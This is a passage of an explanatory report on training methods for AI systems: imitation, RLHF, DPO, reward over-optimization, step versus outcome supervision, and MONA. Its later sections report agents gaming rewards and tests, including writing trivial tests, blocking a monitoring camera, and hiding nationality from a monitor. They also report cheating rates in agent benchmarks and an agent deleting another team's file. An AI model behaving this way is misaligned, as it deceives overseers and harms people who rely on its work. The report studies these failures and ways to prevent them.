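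The explanation is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The reward model adds no information about human preferences, but its bias toward simple functions acts as an assumption about them. If that assumption is right, fewer comparisons are enough. When the reward and policy classes match, there are as many possible rewards as possible policies, so the advantage depends entirely on this bias. Swamy and colleagues cite several proposed reasons why networks favor simple functions, but they do not measure the complexity of the rewards and policies they trained.

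### Tests of the explanation

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues had reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters choose among summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter SFT model, and the smallest did almost as well as the largest. Larger reward models did not help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, but a larger policy wrote better summaries. This is fairly direct evidence that judging these summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.

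They then changed the task in two ways so that judging would no longer be easier. First, they limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and used GPT-4o to supply the comparisons. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear in the same order in a reference summary hidden from the models. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

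| Task and measure | Offline DPO | Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | Offline DPO, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% | 52.2% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% | Not reported |
| Ordinary summaries, ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The advantage of online training nearly disappeared on two-word summaries and vanished with ROUGE-L, as the explanation predicts. But both changes also altered other things. Twenty-five two-word summaries probably include many near-duplicates, so the reward model has little to choose from. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the reference text may be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward would be of little use under any account of RLHF's success. Rewards based on how well a model predicts one reference answer, which did no better than SFT on proofs and general instructions, may have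 a similar problem.

If RLHF helps because it needs fewer comparisons, its lead should eventually shrink as comparisons become plentiful. Swamy and colleagues also trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That may be true, but the experiment did not show the shrinking lead that would distinguish their explanation from one in which online training always helps.

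These tests all use one kind of task and one family of fairly small models, and most use GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues say their hypothesis has the least evidence against it, but acknowledge that the other factors may also contribute.

### Learning to judge without learning to do

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly challenge this idea in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They also find that the reward implied by DPO often ranks replies less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same data. One possible explanation is that raising the reward of a correct answer in DPO also makes the model more likely to write it, so if writing correct answers is hard, learning to judge them this way should be hard too.

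Razin and colleagues prove that a model can judge answers perfectly and still rarely write a correct one. DPO's implied reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high that probability is. A model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than any incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β), where β is DPO's usual coefficient. If δ equals β, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that originally succeeded once in a million attempts could learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still succeed fewer than three times in a million.

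An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. In tests with Pythia-1B, the model behind the implied reward never wrote a correct route, but the implied reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0 percent for a separate reward model.

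Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to wording instead. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings. DPO raises the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other tokens that express the same thing. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate reward model preferred the correct reply every time, while DPO's implied reward did so only about 2 percent of the time.

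The pattern was similar in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general conversations, the policies' implied rewards were usually less accurate than separate reward models when the replies were paraphrased or translated, but at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code. If policies were always worse judges because writing is harder than judging, their implied rewards should have been less accurate on mathematics and code too.

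These results weaken one of Swamy and colleagues' supporting arguments, that separate reward models fit human choices better because they have a simpler function to learn. Sensitivity to wording could produce the same difference. But the results do not refute the claim that RLHF finds better policies by searching a smaller set. DPO is meant to produce a model that writes good answers, but on Hamiltonian cycles it produced one that could only judge them. A large generation–verification gap helps RL only if the policy sometimes succeeds. The model never wrote a correct route for RL to reinforce, so RL with a perfect judge would probably have failed there too.

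### When a separate reward model helps

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give partial theoretical support to the idea that judging is easier than doing. They first ask what happens if a network cannot represent the function it needs, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result |
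|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if the two classes match |

A simple reward with a complicated best policy belongs in the second row. The third row shows the risk of using a reward model, since RL will optimize for its errors too.

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even when both models could represent what they need. In Shi and colleagues' example, a policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can therefore shrink like k log d / n. DPO's error shrinks only like d / n, because the policy's score for the first token also depends on what is likely to follow, which can involve all d features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log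 d is about 69, so DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. This makes Swamy and colleagues' mechanism precise in one case, but it requires a method that looks for rewards with few relevant features. The faster rate also comes from an estimator that is hard to compute, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and data about safe replies. RLHF performed better when they gave it an accurate reward model but froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO performed better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. They also trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward when data were scarce. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' case for a separate reward model,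 although the experiments are small.

Swamy and colleagues argue that online training did not help in the ROUGE-L experiment because judging had become as hard as writing. Shi and colleagues cite the same result as a case in which the policy model was too limited for online DPO to improve on DPO. The experiment did not vary the size of the policy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

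### Simple rewards and demonstrations

A version of the argument for simple rewards also applies to imitation. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidate policies, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in approach or wording. The set of candidates could have to be enormous to include a policy that matches which of these solutions a particular demonstrator would write, even if it is simple to say which solutions are correct.

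*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the true reward belongs to a known, limited set, and lets the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. Cloning can then fail no matter how many demonstrations it has. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards. Under the first, only 0 is correct, and under the second, both answers are. If the first is the true reward, every demonstration is 0, which also fits the second. A policy that answers 0 on questions it has seen and 1 on new ones fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximizing likelihood does not rule it out. A learner that compares the two rewards would answer 0, because it is correct under both.

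A real network would probably answer 0 as well, since that is the simpler pattern. But cloning can also fail when there are only a few policies to choose from. Suppose the demonstrator always gives the correct answer A. One candidate policy spreads its probability evenly over A and 99 wrong answers, and the other spreads it evenly over A and 100 other correct answers. The first gives A a probability of 1/100 and the second 1/101, so cloning selects the first and is wrong 99 percent of the time.

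Joshi and colleagues' learner avoids both failures by giving every candidate reward a weight, initially 1. For each question, it picks the answer accepted by rewards with the highest total weight, then sees a correct demonstration. It discards every reward that rejects the demonstration and doubles the weight of every remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer. It never learns whether its answer was right.

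The total weight never increases, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration, so the discarded weight is at least as large as the added weight. The true reward's weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total, so

M ≤ log₂(number of candidate rewards)

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the rewards that fit the demonstrations can make about half a million.

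This shows that a model can learn a simple reward efficiently from demonstrations in cases where copying them fails. The advantage comes from not having to learn the demonstrator's arbitrary choices among correct answers. Planning plays no part, because Joshi and colleagues treat a whole reply as a single action. Swamy and colleagues tested a different reason for preferring rewards, and shortening replies to two words would not necessarily remove the advantage described here.

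The learner isn't practical as a replacement for SFT because it must keep a weight for every candidate reward, and a neural network has too many possible settings for that. The 19-mistake limit also assumes that every demonstration is correct, although a more general version allows for imperfect demonstrators. The closest practical parallel is Wiliński and colleagues' eight-feature classifier, which did worse than SFT with 4,000 demonstrations until they removed one misleading feature, length. A simple reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but only if it leaves out misleading features.

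## How far a learned reward can be trusted under optimization

A reward model's reliance on a misleading feature such as length does little harm when the model only ranks ordinary replies. It does more harm when training searches for the replies with the highest scores, because the search selects replies that the model overrates as well as replies that are good.

Suppose the true quality of a model's replies has a variance of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error that also has a variance of 1. If both follow a normal distribution and average zero, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives

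expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The highest-scoring of 100 replies then has an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8. A perfect judge would have picked a reply with an average quality of 2.5. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In this mild case, searching harder still improves quality, though by less than the scores rise. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as scores rise, which can happen when the search reaches replies unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where length helps.

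### The over-optimization curves

Asking people to judge a policy repeatedly during training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

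They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the original policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way was RL with PPO, without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

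In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. If we ignore a small 1/n term, log n is 5 at the peak, so n is about 148.

| d | KL divergence | Samples | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing among 22,000 replies is no better here than choosing among six, although the learned reward keeps rising.

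RL moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimize. Their curves look more alike when compared at equal learned reward, and RL reached the higher peak.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β and higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that these policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

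### More comparisons, larger models and ensembles

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help, but did not yield a simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward that optimization could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

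gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the peak gain by only about 40 percent. The formula also suggests that K, the amount of optimization, should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K misses some of the possible improvement, while a larger one risks over-optimization.

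For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to favor either. Growth proportional to √M fitted much worse, at 80.3 percent. Growth was still slow when random noise changed about a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues collected all the comparisons from the original policy and optimized by selecting or reweighting its replies. Collecting new comparisons as a policy changes could give better returns.

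In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) also found that larger reward models consistently led to higher true reward, though they compared very small models, with 160 million and 70 million parameters. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from a larger reward model when it picked the best of up to 25 summaries. That is fairly light optimization, with d at about 1.5, so the reward model's errors may have had little effect.

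Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, but this reduces only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half from an error common to all the models and half from independent errors. Averaging four models lowers the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. According to the review of earlier studies in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust if their members differ in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. Even then, the members share some failures, which a policy can exploit.

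### Refitting the reward during training

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest replies and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting RL over a distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final true reward. By this estimate, going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two.

Wolf and colleagues tested refitting the reward with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared replies that the latest policy gave to 1,000 prompts, and PPO trained a policy on the refitted reward. The gold score collapsed below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive in the fourth.

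Refitting helped even when the reward model was trained on only the latest round's comparisons, so the benefit came partly from where the comparisons were collected, not just their number. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds' models was no better than using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging worked almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

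The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, partly because their outputs had become less varied. In earlier experiments, refitting also stopped PARED from rewarding ever longer replies and limited reward exploitation in Atari games.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also get worse as the policy moves far from its starting point.

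### The KL penalty as a dial

The KL penalty in RLHF lets developers choose how much to trust the reward. For a given prompt, training maximizes

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where β is now the strength of the penalty, not the constant in the over-optimization curves. The best policy has the form given earlier:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof starts from the same rearrangement as DPO:

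r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

When β is very large, exp( r(y)/β ) is close to 1 for every reply, so π\* is close to the reference policy. If the reference policy is an SFT model, this is pure imitation. As β approaches zero, π\* puts all its probability on the replies with the highest learned reward. Computing π\* exactly would require knowing every possible reply, as Zeng and colleagues note, so in practice RL only approximates it.

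An invented example shows how the setting affects quality. The SFT model chooses among three replies. The ordinary reply has a learned reward of 0 and a true quality of 0, the better reply has 1 for both, and the bad reply, which the reward model overrates, has a learned reward of 4 and a true quality of −1.

| β | Ordinary reply | Better reply | Overrated reply | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
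|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 3.72 | −0.85 |

Of these settings, β = 2 is the best. If the third reply had deserved its score of 4, the smallest β would have been best. The learned reward rises as β falls in both cases, so developers need some measure of true quality to choose β.

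The penalty cannot correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made true reward level off earlier but did not improve it at a given KL divergence, so the effect was much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Even a small KL divergence can be unsafe. In the example, the divergence at β = 1 is only 0.75, but the overrated reply has grown from 1 to 27 percent of the output.

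### Errors that come from imitation

Giving more weight to imitation brings back the errors of cloning. One is causal confusion, the reliance on misleading cues that also affected cloned policies in video games. Suppose a driver presses and releases the brake once a minute, and the policy makes 20 decisions a second. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver on 1,198 of the 1,200 decisions in each minute, but it never starts to brake. Researchers call this the copycat problem, the subject of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020).

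*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified the general problem. Its remedy trains a policy to work with many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then lets the policy act in the environment to find out which is right. The paper tested this only on simplified tasks with an added misleading cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) instead proposes varying the starting state to find misleading cues, then hiding them from the policy. This method requires no reward and no further questions to the demonstrator, but the paper demonstrated it on only two simple control tasks.

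A clone also copies real flaws, at about the demonstrators' rate unless low-temperature sampling amplifies them. If 5 percent of the demonstrations contain an invented citation, further training moves the clone's rate toward 5 percent, but the training objective doesn't push it past that.

Language models can also copy a skilled demonstrator's style without the skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated the models' outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training data did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. A likely reason is that every training example shows ChatGPT's style, while a particular fact may appear in only one.

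Later evidence shows that imitation can also transfer skill. Qwen2.5-32B, after being distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did well on contest mathematics, which requires more than imitating a style. Its training examples included worked-out reasoning, and it was larger than the models of 2023 and probably more capable before distillation. But a skilled teacher is not always enough, as Hou and colleagues found when they trained a model on solutions from a larger and stronger one.

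### How errors grow and how visible they are

| Error | Effect of more training | What the training curve shows | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over-optimization | Quality rises, then falls | Learned reward keeps rising | New judgments of the policy's outputs |
| Causal confusion | May persist if every demonstration contains the same cue | Low loss | Running the policy |
| Copied flaws | Their rate approaches the demonstrators' | Falling loss | Inspecting the demonstrations or outputs |
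| Style without skill | Style improves faster than skill | Falling loss | Tests with answers that can be checked |

Over-optimization can do more damage than copied flaws because it can turn a rare mistake into the policy's usual behavior, as happened with the overrated reply in the example. Demonstrations limit how common a copied flaw becomes, although a robot trained by imitation can still compound small errors into large ones. But over-optimization is easier to stop in time if developers keep collecting reliable judgments of the policy's outputs, because quality usually improves before it declines.

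People have trouble judging results reliably when bad ones look good. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Experiments with a gold reward model leave out this kind of error because they treat the gold model's scores as true quality, so their curves probably understate the risk on tasks that people find hard to judge. Casual human ratings are also a poor way to detect models that have learned style without skill, since crowd workers in the 2023 study were impressed by models that had learned little besides style.

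### Cheating by current agents

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with each model's results averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

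Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

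These rates do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in pretraining, demonstrations, rewards and safety training all at once. An agent could also have learned to cheat from a programmed reward with a gap in its rules, so a high rate is not evidence against learned rewards in particular. A proper test would train the same starting model with different methods and compare the results.

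Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Without any change to their training, agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

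## Choosing between demonstrations and evaluations for oversight

People can guide the training of an AI system in four ways. They can demonstrate the behavior they want, correct the system while it acts, compare finished results, or judge individual steps. Each method requires different skills from people and leaves different errors undetected.

| Request | What the person must be able to do | Time it takes | Errors it lets through |
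|---|---|---|---|
| Show the behavior | Perform the task well | A full performance per example | The demonstrator's own faults, and situations that never came up |
| Correct it as it happens | Notice trouble in time and recover from it | Watching the system work, with less to correct as it improves | Mistakes that look harmless until it is too late |
| Compare outcomes | Tell which result is better | One judgment per pair, short or long depending on the result | Results that only look good, and good results reached in a bad way |
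| Judge single steps | Understand each step and where it leads | Many judgments per attempt | Plausible but wrong steps, and harm that no single step reveals |

Judging steps can take more expertise than judging results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chips. Measuring power use and area is enough to score a finished layout, but judging the decisions that led to it takes detailed knowledge of chip design.

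### Judging answers or judging steps

Uesato and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, while process supervision covers every step of the reasoning. Their most outcome-based method used RL to train the model on its own solutions that had correct final answers. Their simplest process-based method was SFT on solutions written by people. The outcome-based method needed one to four tokens of human labeling per problem, while SFT needed hundreds.

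They also trained two reward models, one on final answers and the other on labels from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The table gives error rates in percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. A reasoning error means the final answer was right but at least one step was wrong.

| Training | How the model's answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors |
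|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| SFT on written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| SFT on written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT on written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| RL on the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

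Training on outcome labels, which are cheaper to collect than written solutions, led to nearly as many correct answers but more faulty reasoning. One solution reached the correct number after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for reasoning errors are noisy because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

RL on the learned reward did better than RL on the answer check used to train the reward model. The reward model had apparently learned to check the reasoning, since its scores agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time but with its own training labels only 77 percent. Recognizing a valid step may be easier for a network than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad behavior in other domains can help produce a highly rated result. For example, an assistant may raise its users'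 reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their labelers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

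The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained all the small reward models on identical solutions, and the large step-trained model supplied the labels in place of humans. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. They also did better than models trained on outcome labels from the large model, which could reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, so errors in answer checking don't explain the whole advantage. Choosing convincing wrong solutions for labeling made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The study did not use RL, so it does not show what happens when a policy is optimized against a step-trained reward model.

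The theoretical results are less clear. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data have good coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the horizon, which can be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives an advantage for step labels of about n / ln n for a chain of n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible because a polynomial factor can be as large as n / ln n.

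People may no longer have to label the steps of math solutions. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from the proof checker Lean. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model checks each step of a solution and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for that prediction. With 3,200 labeled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding mistaken steps, higher than every other trained step judge compared. This supports the earlier finding that outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps.

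Outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that step judges for agents therefore estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome, and that a policy can exploit a learned step judge as it can any other learned reward.

### Staying close to what people do

The main safety argument for imitation is that people rarely do catastrophic things. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, so training a system to be hard to tell apart from people discourages such behavior.

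Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One is that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and a part of the network that makes these decisions might seek power in order to predict better. They reply that such a part would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its experience would include no effect on the outside world, so it would have no reason to try to influence it.

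In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano accepts that a system that never does anything its user wouldn't do would rule out most catastrophes. He doubts that real systems can imitate people this closely, because machines and people have different abilities. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds, succeeding 95 percent of the time and knocking them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The KL divergence from the robot to the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails, but it is infinite if the robot has any chance of succeeding slowly, because the person never stacks slowly.

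These two arguments concern different systems. Cohen and Hutter assume an imitator good enough to pass for a person, while Christiano's robot cannot imitate that well. Current systems are in between. A clone that is accurate in familiar situations may still behave unlike any demonstrator in new ones, so the safety argument is strongest where the demonstrations cover the system's work well.

Christiano suggests two ways around the gap in abilities. A person could produce demonstrations with help from another AI system, which would also raise the limit set by human skill. Alternatively, developers could maximize a reward for achieving what the demonstrator was trying to do. He considers the second sensible, but it brings back the risks of optimizing a reward.

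The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to provide some of both benefits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a policy that stays close to an imitator may still stray far from the people being imitated. Suppose that in some unfamiliar situation a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a policy always takes that action, its KL divergence from the imitator is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which may be within the allowed limit, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

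A general theorem applies to an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data. After any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. More demonstrations do little to prevent this, because new kinds of simple event keep occurring.

To see whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, play both a teacher and a student. They used RL to train the teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded and limiting its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was a safe score. Once both had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 judged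 the original model's conversations better 85 percent of the time with a limit of 10 and 89 percent with a limit of 20. The experiment was small and its reward crude, but it shows that a model's behavior can change completely while its average divergence per token stays low.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that can ask a person for help. It considers every plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and a person has to be available to answer.

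### Rewarding a step without rewarding its results

A reward can also go wrong when an early action makes later actions easier to score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to prevent this while still allowing the system to do better than imitation. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary RL counts every reward that follows an action, MONA counts only

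rₜ + approvalₜ

where rₜ is the immediate reward and approvalₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the program then earns 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL trains the model to maximize the total, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests themselves, which earn 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favor trivial ones.

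The experiment followed this pattern. Ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on thorough tests that neither method had trained on. In a second test, the model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The decisions still depended on nationality after ordinary RL but not after MONA, even though both methods received the same feedback.

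The third test was a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score with two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, based on the published data, that ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of runs. MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of runs.

Those runs used perfect approval. Heath replaced it with approval learned by classifiers, and the best agent again never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may just have needed more training. The classifiers had also learned from examples of the cheat, which a real overseer often lacks.

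MONA does not help when a single action is enough to cheat, such as writing a program that stores the tests' expected outputs. The overseer's approval also has to come from prediction, because when Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a frozen copy of the model completed the task, the loan decisions again came to depend on nationality. The method also loses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee, like AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought could be detected and corrected.

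### Five questions to ask before training

An overseer can answer most of the questions that decide between these methods with small trials.

- **Can anyone do the task well?** Several people can attempt it, and others can score the attempts.
- **Can anyone judge it?** Judges can rate results of known quality, including flawed ones made to look good.
- **Can mistakes be undone?** A skilled person can take over from a bad position and try to recover.
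- **Will deployment differ from the data?** A list of expected conditions shows which ones the demonstrations lack.
- **Can the system stumble on success?** The starting model can attempt a sample of tasks many times.

In the table, "strong" means that experiments in several settings agree. "Moderate" means that the experiments cover few kinds of task or don't control for an important difference. "Weak" means that the case rests on small tests or on reasoning. A task can match more than one row.

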